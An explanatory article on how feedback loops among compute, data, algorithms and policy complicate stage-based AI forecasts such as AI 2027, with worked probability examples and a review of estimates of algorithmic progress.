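# Feedback among data, algorithms and policy in AI progress, and how forecasters handle it

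## What drives AI progress, and what is a feedback loop?

AI progress is improvement in what artificial intelligence systems can do, or in how cheaply they can do it. Its three main technical inputs are compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power that developers use to develop, train and run AI systems. They often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step on a chip. Data are the text, images, recordings and exercises that a system learns from. Algorithms are the procedures by which it learns, including the model's design and how developers train it. Policy here means the rules and public spending that governments use to alter the supply of these three inputs.

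Each of these four affects the others. Better algorithms produce models that can write training data. More capable models earn money that pays for chips. These models also worry legislators, who may then restrict or subsidise chips or data. To estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, a forecaster can divide its development into successive stages and date each one, as stage-based models do, or try to trace the loops of influence among the four. The second approach requires some vocabulary, most of which an engineer published in 1961.

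### Compute, data and algorithms

The three technical inputs are usually called the "AI triad". Buchanan introduced the term in 2020 in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a paper for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), though computer scientists had long divided the subject this way. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. The engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. They designed a model with around 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to predict the next word, and ran it for days on high-performance computers.

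*The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer list, which adds energy, and humans and organisations. Here, energy can count as part of the supply of compute, and researchers as part of what produces algorithms. The paper's survey of regulation, current to mid-2024, shows that policy can target each input separately. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation of 2018 governs data, while the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. China had no compute threshold, but it required developers to register information on how they trained their algorithms and to pass a security self-assessment.

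Because a better algorithm can replace some compute, forecasters often combine the two into one number, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. As a simple gauge, they note that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

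Suppose a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later its researchers can reach the same capability with a third of the compute, so algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The lab has also bought enough chips to spend 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on its next model. Measured against the old methods, its effective compute is now

3 × 4 × 10²⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

twelve times the starting figure. The new model should be about as capable as one that the old methods would have needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The made-up numbers are close to real ones: *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of effective compute in pretraining, the first phase of training, at over tenfold a year.

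If a lab needs less compute because it filters its training text better, the measure counts the gain as algorithmic efficiency even though the algorithm hasn't changed. For this reason, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, prefers the term "software progress" and calls "algorithmic progress" probably a misnomer. The multiplication is a simplification, since some improvements help large training runs more than small ones.

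### Stocks, flows and loops

The vocabulary for loops comes from system dynamics, which Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out in his book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). He had worked on servomechanisms, devices that sense and correct their own errors, and he applied the idea to factories and later to cities. IEEE's *System Dynamics* traces part of the framework to electrical circuits, where a capacitor accumulates charge and a current changes that charge.

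Forrester (2009), in *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics*, sorts every variable in a system into stocks and flows. A stock is an accumulation, such as the water in a bath, and a flow is a rate that changes a stock, such as how fast water comes out of the tap. Company accounts follow the same division, with stocks on the balance sheet and flows in the profit and loss statement. In AI, the chips a company has installed are a stock and the chips that arrive this quarter are a flow. The text it has collected and the training methods its researchers know are also stocks.

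A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a change in one factor comes back to affect that same factor. A reinforcing loop amplifies the original change, while a balancing loop counteracts it. The chain usually includes a delay, which causes more trouble than people might expect.

Donella Meadows gives the example of a car dealer in *Thinking in Systems* (2009). The cars on the lot are a stock, which deliveries add to and sales reduce. The dealer wants enough cars for ten days of sales, so she orders more when the lot falls short. This is a balancing loop, because the orders close the gap. But the correction takes time, because the dealer averages sales over five days before deciding that they have changed, each order makes up only a third of any shortfall, and the factory takes five days to deliver.

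Suppose a car dealer sells 20 cars a day and keeps 200 in stock, and demand then rises permanently by 10 percent, to 22 a day. Her target stock rises to 220. No enlarged order can arrive for at least five days, during which the lot loses two cars a day, so her stock falls to 190 or fewer, at least 30 below her target. She orders heavily, keeps ordering while earlier orders are still on the road, ends up with too many cars, and then cuts back too far. The stock swings up and down around its new target. In Meadows's simulation, the dealer then tries to react faster by making up shortfalls over two days instead of three, and the swings get much worse. Stretching the adjustment to six days greatly reduces them.

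The car industry as a whole has a reinforcing loop. When dealers order more cars, factories hire, the new employees buy cars, and dealers order still more. In a slump, the same loop drives orders and hiring down, so a reinforcing loop doesn't always produce growth. Whether growth speeds up depends on how strongly each factor responds to the one before it (its elasticity).

The car trade also shows the difference between exogenous and endogenous quantities. Customer demand is exogenous to a single dealer because it comes from outside her business. Her orders are endogenous because her sales and stock determine them. For the industry as a whole, demand is endogenous too, since carmaking pays some of the wages spent on cars. Whether demand is called exogenous or endogenous therefore depends more on where the modeller draws the model's boundary than on demand itself. Meadows's test of a model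 includes the question "What is driving the driving factors?"

Economic models of AI differ in which feedback loops they include. Cunningham and colleagues start with versions that hold compute and data fixed, then add one in which more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more of both. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, likewise lets economic growth feed investment in AI, which builds up a stock of effective compute. The diagrams in Cunningham and colleagues' paper leave out policy, although the paper mentions, outside the model, that political and regulatory constraints could slow deployment. Leaving policy out is a reasonable way to keep a model tractable, but it amounts to assuming that governments won't react to what the model predicts.

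An AI company's spending on chips is part of a feedback loop like the one in the car trade. A better model brings in revenue and the expectation of more. The company and its investors spend the money on chips, and the chips allow a larger training run, which produces a better model. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

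The same business also has a balancing loop. Larger clusters of chips take longer to build, and cautious investors want to see returns from one cluster before they pay for the next. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning and deployment. Simple extrapolation gave a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times moved the date to about 2035. That calculation assumed OpenAI's compute stock was growing 2.2-fold a year, a rate inferred from its spending. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the company's compute spending was growing threefold a year, so the slowdown was not yet visible in spending, although labs spend the money before the chips are running.

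### The links and their delays

Software improvements feed back into AI progress the fastest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers can use a better training algorithm in their next run. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months and that later adjustments, such as fine-tuning, take much less. The estimate covers both algorithms and synthetic data (training data that AI models produce).

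AI ideas used to take far longer to be put to use. *Datasets Over Algorithms* (KDnuggets, 2016) summarises Wissner-Gross's count of the most publicised AI advances over thirty years. On average, an advance came about 18 years after its key algorithm was proposed, but sooner after its key dataset became available. A handful of famous successes is weak evidence for an average, but it suggests that "delay" can mean either the time taken to use a known method or the time until somebody has the data to make it work.

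Links that depend on construction are slower. Epoch AI allows half a year for buying chips, one to two years for building a data centre and four to five for building a new cutting-edge chip factory, or fab. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power capacity ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

The delay for policy depends heavily on the country and the instrument. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Once a rule is in force, how quickly it has an effect depends partly on whether it acts on a stock or a flow. A ban on chip sales stops the flow and leaves installed chips running. It can still have a large effect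 within a year, because the total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A buyer that had kept pace with that growth and then lost all access would still have all its chips a year later, but only about 30 percent (1 ÷ 3.3) of what it would otherwise have had.

Forecasts are also a cause of AI progress. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues that expectations about AI's future productivity already shape investment, construction and pressure on institutions. A government can therefore act on a prediction before the predicted thing exists, even if it never does. Forecasters use the term "reflexivity" for a forecast's effect on the events it predicts.

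| Link | What happens, and in which direction | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Data → algorithms | More or better data make new methods workable and raise measured efficiency | About 3 months if the data go into the next training run; years if researchers must first find the method |
| Algorithms → data | Better models write, filter and grade training data for later models | About 3 months, one training run by Forethought's estimate; less for fine-tuning |
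| Policy → data | Privacy and copyright rules shrink the usable supply; public data releases enlarge it | Often years to pass a law; new collection changes once it applies |
| Policy → compute | Export controls and slow permits reduce supply; subsidies and fast permits raise it | Immediate for banned sales; about 4.5 years for an average US federal environmental review in 2010–2018, as Epoch AI notes |
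| Policy → algorithms | Filing and testing duties can slow work; research grants speed it up; limits on chips change which research pays | Months for duties on developers, years for grants (rough guesses) |
| Capability → policy | New abilities and incidents prompt restrictions, or subsidies to keep up with rivals | Under a year to several years |
| Capability → revenue and investment | Better models sell more and attract capital; disappointing ones do the opposite | Weeks to months after release (a rough guess) |
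| Investment → compute | Money becomes working chips | 0.5 year for chips, 1–2 years for a data centre, 4–5 years for a new fab |
| Forecast → policy | Expected abilities create pressure to restrict or to spend | No typical figure; can precede the event |

Together, these links form feedback loops that operate at very different speeds. A new fab takes four to five years. In that time, a lab training back to back could finish sixteen to twenty three-month runs, each using lessons from the one before. A law that takes three years to pass would arrive about twelve such runs after the model that prompted it.

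## What do stage-based models assume, and how does feedback break them?

Some people use a stage-based model only to describe which of its successive stages a technology has reached, and they can do this correctly without knowing what happens next. Others give every stage a date or a length to predict when the last one will arrive. These predictions depend on how the stages affect one another, so feedback loops make them harder to get right.

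### From the laboratory to the market

The classic example is the linear model of innovation, in which basic research leads to applied research and development, then to production and diffusion. According to *The Linear Model of Innovation*, a history of the idea, nobody has documented where the model came from. Most writers have taken it for granted, though some trace it to *Science: The Endless Frontier*, Vannevar Bush's 1945 report on American research policy.

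Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), objected that the sequence has no feedback. Sales figures and users' complaints never reach the designers in it, although real products improve because they do. They also objected that it starts with research. An engineer who wants a better carburettor first considers whether she already knows a device that would work, then asks colleagues, searches the literature and talks to experts. She needs a research project, which is slow and expensive, only if all of that fails. Sometimes the product creates the need for the science. Thomas Edison had to pay a mathematician to analyse the parallel circuit because his lighting system depended on it.

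Kline and Rosenberg's replacement, the chain-linked model, begins with design and has five paths. The central path runs from there through development and production to marketing. Feedback links run back along it, including one from users to the next round of design. Other links connect every step to existing knowledge, and to new research when that knowledge isn't enough. Research can also lead directly to a design, and industry supports science, for instance by supplying instruments.

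They also thought it was a mistake to treat an innovation as becoming available on a precise date. Generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity took 7 pounds of coal in 1910 but less than nine-tenths of a pound by the 1960s, because of many small improvements that few people could name. They cite John Enos's study of four new oil-refining processes, which found that introducing a process cut costs by an average of 1.5 percent a year, while improving it afterwards cut them by considerably more. A forecaster who looked only at when each process was introduced would have missed the larger part of the gain.

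### Levels of capability

In AI, the stages are often levels of ability on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. In the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a scale that compares AI systems with people. Level 0 is no AI. A Level 1 system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person, a Level 2 system at least matches the median skilled adult, and a Level 3 system reaches the 90th percentile. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Level 4 is the 99th percentile and Level 5 is better than every human.

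A general system is rated at a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at Level 1, even though it could write short essays and simple code at Level 2.

Morris and colleagues' scale describes what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so a legal ban wouldn't lower a system's level. Like the levels of driving automation that inspired it, the scale has no dates. They add that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and that a system able to learn new skills may reach the next level sooner. That would be a reinforcing loop, and a good reason not to assume the levels will arrive at even intervals.

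OpenAI drew up its own list in 2024. As reported in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), its five levels were:

1. chatbots, which can converse
2. reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. agents, which can take actions
4. innovators, which can aid in invention
5. organizations, which can do the work of an organization

That July, executives told staff that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (2024). She thought the list might suggest steady progress, but that OpenAI could just as well skip a level or two. The levels may not have to come in this order. A chatbot that can't take actions (Level 3) may still help with an invention (Level 4), and if that invention is a better way to train AI, it would bring Level 3 closer.

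Giving an AI system a single level also hides how uneven its abilities are. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposed a profile of ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. The profile would compare a system on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could beat almost everyone at reasoning and still fall below the median at learning.

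*A Definition of AGI* (2025) warns that a system's strengths can compensate for its weaknesses in ways that look like general ability, which leads people to misjudge when AGI will arrive.

### From capability to social change

Other stage models describe how a technology is adopted. In *Better Future through AI*, Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues (2019) argued that computing and the web both went through four phases: common standards, ease of use, consumer creation and finally a role as basic infrastructure. They argued that AI would have to go through the same phases to become powerful enough to run much of society's infrastructure. They recommended a policy for each phase. In the third, when ordinary people build their own AI applications, they thought governments should watch and learn before regulating. Governments didn't keep to that timetable. China, for example, introduced rules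 on generative AI early.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses three stages. The first, capability existence, begins when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. The second, operational deployment, begins when that ability becomes part of widely used products or workflows. The third, societal transformation, begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

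This distinction resolves some apparent disagreements. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because one is predicting when the technology will exist and the other when it will change employment.

The length of the gaps between stages is harder to predict. Sarma and colleagues cite the electrification of American factories as a precedent, in which productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Language models wrote most of the prose in their RAND report and staff checked it, so the figure is only as reliable as the historical research the report cites, which includes Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*.

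Sarma and colleagues warn decision-makers not to assume that such gaps will hold for AI. Companies can distribute software almost instantly through the cloud. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, according to an analyst's note reported by Reuters and cited by RAND. A sufficiently capable AI system might also help deploy itself, which would shorten the deployment stage. Forecasters could then no longer estimate the length of that stage from the history of electric motors.

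### The milestones of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, comes with a chain of dated milestones. The first is a "superhuman coder", an AI agent that would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. With 5 percent of its compute, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used two methods to estimate when this milestone would be reached. One extended the trend in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human. The other, which Lifland trusted more, worked in stages. It started with the date when AI systems would match about the best human on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic then listed the gaps between passing that test and doing the real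 job, and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

Lifland's median estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for larger codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests, 1.4 for several linked projects at once, 1.7 for the specialised work of an AI company, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. These add up to 42.5 months. The estimates from FutureSearch, a group of professional forecasters who also took part, add up to about 75. (Medians of skewed estimates don't strictly add, so the real calculation was a simulation with many random draws.)

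Instead of using a plain sum, Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation gave the gaps a positive correlation, since if one turned out to be hard, the others probably would too. It also made progress speed up as AI took over more of the research. The resulting median date for the superhuman coder was 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) covers the stages after the superhuman coder, taking as given the scenario's date of March 2027 for that milestone. For each gap between stages, it estimates how long human researchers would need without help from AI, and how many times faster AI would make algorithmic progress.

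| Milestone | Median date | Time to the next milestone with human researchers only (median) | Speedup of algorithmic progress from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 15 percent chance of none, otherwise 4 years | 5-fold |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25-fold |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250-fold |
| Artificial superintelligence (much better than the best human at every cognitive task) | April 2028 | – | 2,000-fold |

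The three gaps would take roughly 4 + 19 + 95 = 118 years without AI's help, but they take 13 months with it. At a constant 250-fold speedup, for example, 95 years of work takes about four and a half months, close to the five months between the last two dates. So almost the whole result comes from one reinforcing loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland left out the loop in which revenue pays for chips, because they held training compute fixed. They later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

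A small mistake in a feedback loop matters when a forecast depends heavily on that loop. Lifland and Jurkovic found a bug in the code for their own part of the forecast. In their example, the code had AI speeding up progress 3.06-fold at the halfway point instead of 1.87-fold. The bug shifted the median date of the superhuman coder by about nine months. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced both earlier models, put the full automation of coding three to five years later, in significant part because it assumed smaller speedups before that point.

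### What a dated sequence takes for granted

Anyone who predicts a date by adding up the lengths of stages assumes that the stages come in a fixed order, that earlier stages affect later ones but never the reverse, that each stage's length can be estimated separately, and that the surrounding conditions stay stable.

Assuming a fixed order of milestones is safest when the order follows from their definitions. In Lifland and Jurkovic's list, each milestone is a harder version of the one before, so none can be reached before its predecessor. Two can still arrive together, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. The list may also be incomplete. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people tend to discover new gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. One reply is that the warning is fair, but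 that with earlier benchmarks it was usually clearer that passing them would fall far short of AGI.

The order of RAND's stages doesn't follow from their definitions in the same way. A company has to build a system before deploying it, but investors and governments can respond to a forecast of the system, so some economic and geopolitical effects may come before the capability. The stages also overlap, because companies sell one model while building the next.

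These sales also break the assumption that earlier stages affect later ones but not the reverse. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and adds ten years for deployment and social change, which gives 2040. The company trying to build AGI pays for its chips partly with revenue from the models it already sells. If customers adopt those models slowly, that revenue arrives later and AGI is delayed too. A forecaster who accounts for slow adoption by lengthening only the last ten years will still predict a date that is too early.

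Estimating stages separately fails when the length of one stage depends on what another produced. The estimate for the last gap in *AI 2027* depended on how much the researchers could rely on AI. It was 95 years without AI and about five months with it. RAND's stages have a similar problem if computer scientists estimate capability and economists estimate transformation, each with their own assumptions about chips and regulation. Both estimates may be sensible on their own but describe different futures.

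Kline and Rosenberg note that scientists had largely finished the basic research on synthetic rubber before the First World War, but the product had poor prospects as long as natural rubber was cheap. It became economically important when the Second World War cut the supply of natural rubber, so no one could have predicted the length of the delay from the chemistry alone.

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that neither governments nor companies would deliberately slow AI down, and that there would be no major supply chain disruptions. They also gave broader forecasts that allowed for factors outside their models, such as geopolitics and the wider economy. Allowing for these factors moved Lifland's median from 2028 under the method based on gaps to 2030, Jurkovic's from 2027 to 2028 and FutureSearch's from 2032 to 2033. FutureSearch's commentary, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, says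 it is hard to consider every factor when forecasting within a model.

The assumption of no deliberate slowdown becomes harder to defend as the rest of the forecast comes true. An AI system that outperforms a company's best engineers could make a government intervene. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes social and cultural progress as political actions and reactions that push against each other until they reach a temporary balance. A forecaster who includes AI's boost to research but leaves out the political reaction will tend to predict dates that are too early, unless governments react by supporting AI development.

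### An example with three stages

Suppose an AI project has three stages left, each equally likely to last 1, 3 or 5 years. The average total is 9 years, but the chance of finishing in only 3 depends on how the stages' durations are related.

If the stages are independent, the project finishes in 3 years only if all three happen to be short. The chance of that is

1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27,

or about 4 percent.

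If a common cause, such as the supply of chips, makes all three stages fast or slow together, then every stage takes 1 year, every stage takes 3, or every stage takes 5. The chance of finishing in 3 years is then 1 in 3. A strong reinforcing loop can have the same effect if a fast first stage makes the later stages fast too.

Suppose, by contrast, that the stages form a balancing loop, in which a fast first stage provokes rules that slow the second, while a slow first stage worries nobody and the second goes quickly. If the first stage takes 1, 3 or 5 years, the second takes 5, 3 or 1 years respectively, so the two always take 6 years together. The third stage takes at least 1 year, so the total is at least 7 years.

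| How the stages are connected | Chance of finishing in 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 7 years | Within 9 years | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 15% | 37% | 63% | 9 years |
| One common cause | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 9 years |
| Rules offset a fast or slow first stage | 0% | 0% | 33% | 67% | 9 years |

The average is the same in all three cases, and the chances of finishing within 7 or 9 years hardly differ, so a forecaster who only wants a typical date loses little accuracy by treating the stages as independent. The assumption is less safe for anyone who has to prepare for the earliest plausible date. If a common cause is at work, assuming independence understates the chance of a three-year finish by a factor of nine. If a balancing loop is at work, a three-year finish is impossible, but assuming independence gives it a 4 percent chance.

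The example understates how much feedback can disrupt stage-based forecasts, because the odds for each stage considered alone stay the same. In *AI 2027*, the feedback loop shortens the stages themselves, turning more than a century into about a year, so the average changes as well.

### When stages are good enough

Stages can describe AI progress without any of the four assumptions. Policymakers can also tie different policies to different stages. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety and security measures should respond to capability, since a dangerous ability can matter before many people have access to it. Labour and education policy can wait for measurable economic effects, which leave more time to adjust.

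A forecaster can also keep the stages and add feedback loops to them, as in the *AI 2027* models. Critics can then dispute how strong those loops are, or ask why others are missing, without rejecting stages altogether.

Weak loops may do little harm. In the three-stage example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a common cause controls all three stages, and a 90 percent chance that they are independent. The chance of finishing in 3 years is then

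0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 1/27 ≈ 0.067,

or about 7 percent instead of 4. The average total is still 9 years. That makes no difference to most plans, though anyone whose main concern is a very early finish should notice that its probability has almost doubled.

A slow feedback loop may act too late to matter. Suppose the first stage takes one year and alarms legislators, and the other two stages would also take a year each without new rules. If legislators need three years to pass a law, as the EU did with its AI Act, the law passes a year after the project has finished. If they need only nine months, the second stage has three months left when the law passes. The seven-year minimum in the example therefore holds only if the rules take effect almost immediately, or if legislators prepared them before the first stage ended.

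## How do data and algorithms depend on each other?

Better training data can make a new algorithm work, and better algorithms can improve training data. This fast feedback loop is hard to see in the figures forecasters rely on, because the usual measures of algorithmic efficiency include the gains from data.

### What compute doesn't explain

Economists face a similar problem when they measure growth. They estimate how much of a country's extra output came from additional workers and machines, and attribute the rest to productivity, which nobody observes directly.

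AI researchers credit algorithms with whatever gain extra compute doesn't explain. Few people can afford to rerun old methods at full scale to measure the difference directly, so most estimates come from the published results of existing models.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well each predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The prediction error is known as the loss. They started from a formula by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

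L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let N and D count for more each year, as if later models had more parameters and more training text than they really did. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth of "effective" N and D gives the growth of effective compute.

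Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months. That is a gain of 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 a year, which people usually round to threefold. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, though no pair of models in the data showed a gain that large. The preprint gave a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The conference version gave a wider interval of 2 to 22 months, even though it used a lower confidence level of 90 percent. That interval corresponds to an annual gain of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

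Ho and colleagues say they can't separate better data from better use of data, because both appear as a larger D in the formula.

The method also assumes that all labs have equally good software at any given time. But the labs with the most compute may also have had the best software, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. According to Epoch AI, an analysis by Parker Whitfill suggests that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its original value.

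### Why the estimates differ

Later estimates are mostly higher, and they still disagree widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. To find out how much capability compute buys, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Across the three, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Leading models were also improving by 0.297 units a year that compute didn't explain. The annual gain in efficiency was therefore

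e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The answer is 4 using the Llama 2 family alone and 20 using Llama 3.1 alone. If compute adds little capability, more of the observed progress must be attributed to software, so misestimating the effect of compute also means misestimating the effect of algorithms.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on how researchers average their results. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates a separate trend for each level of capability. The median trend is 16-fold a year, while an average weighted by judgment gives 60-fold. At the low end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold. Its main source tracks the compute needed to run a model at a given score on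 science questions, not the compute needed to train it.

| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training compute for equal text prediction | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for equal scores across benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Training compute to match a capability someone has already reached | 20-fold (best guess) | 2 to 200 |
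| Epoch AI | All training compute, including later training stages | 10-fold (best guess) | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly compute to run a model at a fixed score | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Some of this spread comes from the rows measuring different things, not from disagreement. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because a follower can train on the leader's outputs, and the usual count of the follower's compute leaves out what went into the leader's model. But a forecaster still has to choose a rate, and over three years, 2.5-fold a year compounds to about 16-fold and 20-fold a year to 8,000-fold.

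### Old ideas that improve with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold figure. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model to see how much it contributed. They used a small Transformer, the design behind most language models since 2017, and tested activation functions, position encodings, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers. Almost every change saved less than half the compute.

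The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but training with all the changes together gave 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other papers for improvements they hadn't tested: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3-fold for better datasets and about 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens. The combined improvement was 76-fold, which left a gap of about 290-fold.

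They found most of the missing gain by changing the size of the models. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and measured how fast the reducible part of the loss fell as compute grew. It fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.067 for LSTMs, −0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and −0.093 for a modern Transformer.

These differences look tiny. But for an LSTM to match the 2017-style Transformer, its compute has to grow as the Transformer's compute raised to the power

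0.089/0.067 ≈ 1.33.

The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as compute to the power 0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 2017 levels of compute, the advantage was about 77-fold. The compute used to train notable models then grew about 4.1-fold a year, or nearly 5,000-fold in six years. That growth alone would raise the advantage to about 1,200-fold by 2023, even with no new algorithms.

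This is scale-dependent progress. Gundlach and colleagues identify a second case, which concerns data directly. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised labs to use most of any extra compute on larger models. Under their rule, a hundred times more compute means a model 29 times larger and a dataset only 3.5 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that both should grow about equally, which in this example means about 10 times each. The mistake did little harm in small training runs and more in large ones. Correcting it was an algorithmic improvement, but it also made labs want far more text.

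At 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to early Transformers, a 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla correction and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else they counted. Together, before rounding, these come to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. Better data, better tokenisers or many small inventions could explain the 6.5-fold gap between their figure and the 22,000-fold one.

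The weak point is the extrapolation from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed at a point the experiments covered. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers but little time learning how to train large LSTMs, so the comparison may overstate the Transformer's advantage. Still, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in all of these variations.

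The growth rate measured for algorithms also depends on the baseline they are compared with. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but it has a constant 2-fold advantage over ordinary Transformers, so its growth rate relative to them is zero.

A forecaster who extends the historical trend in algorithmic progress is therefore also assuming that compute will keep growing, because some of that progress would stop if compute stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, estimates that holding training runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have lengthened the halving time from about 7 months to about 13. Most of the remaining progress came from a single change, the switch to Transformers.

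### How much of the progress is data?

Gundlach and colleagues cite a September 2026 experiment that compared datasets, which their own study did not do. The experimenters took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The first dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last was UltraFineWeb, which draws on far larger web crawls and uses a trained classifier to keep the pages most likely to improve a model.

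They then trained old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Because loss depends on the text, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, most of them multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data were equivalent to 12 times as much compute (1.51 times per year), and six years of improvements in recipes were equivalent to 3.7 times as much (1.24 times per year).

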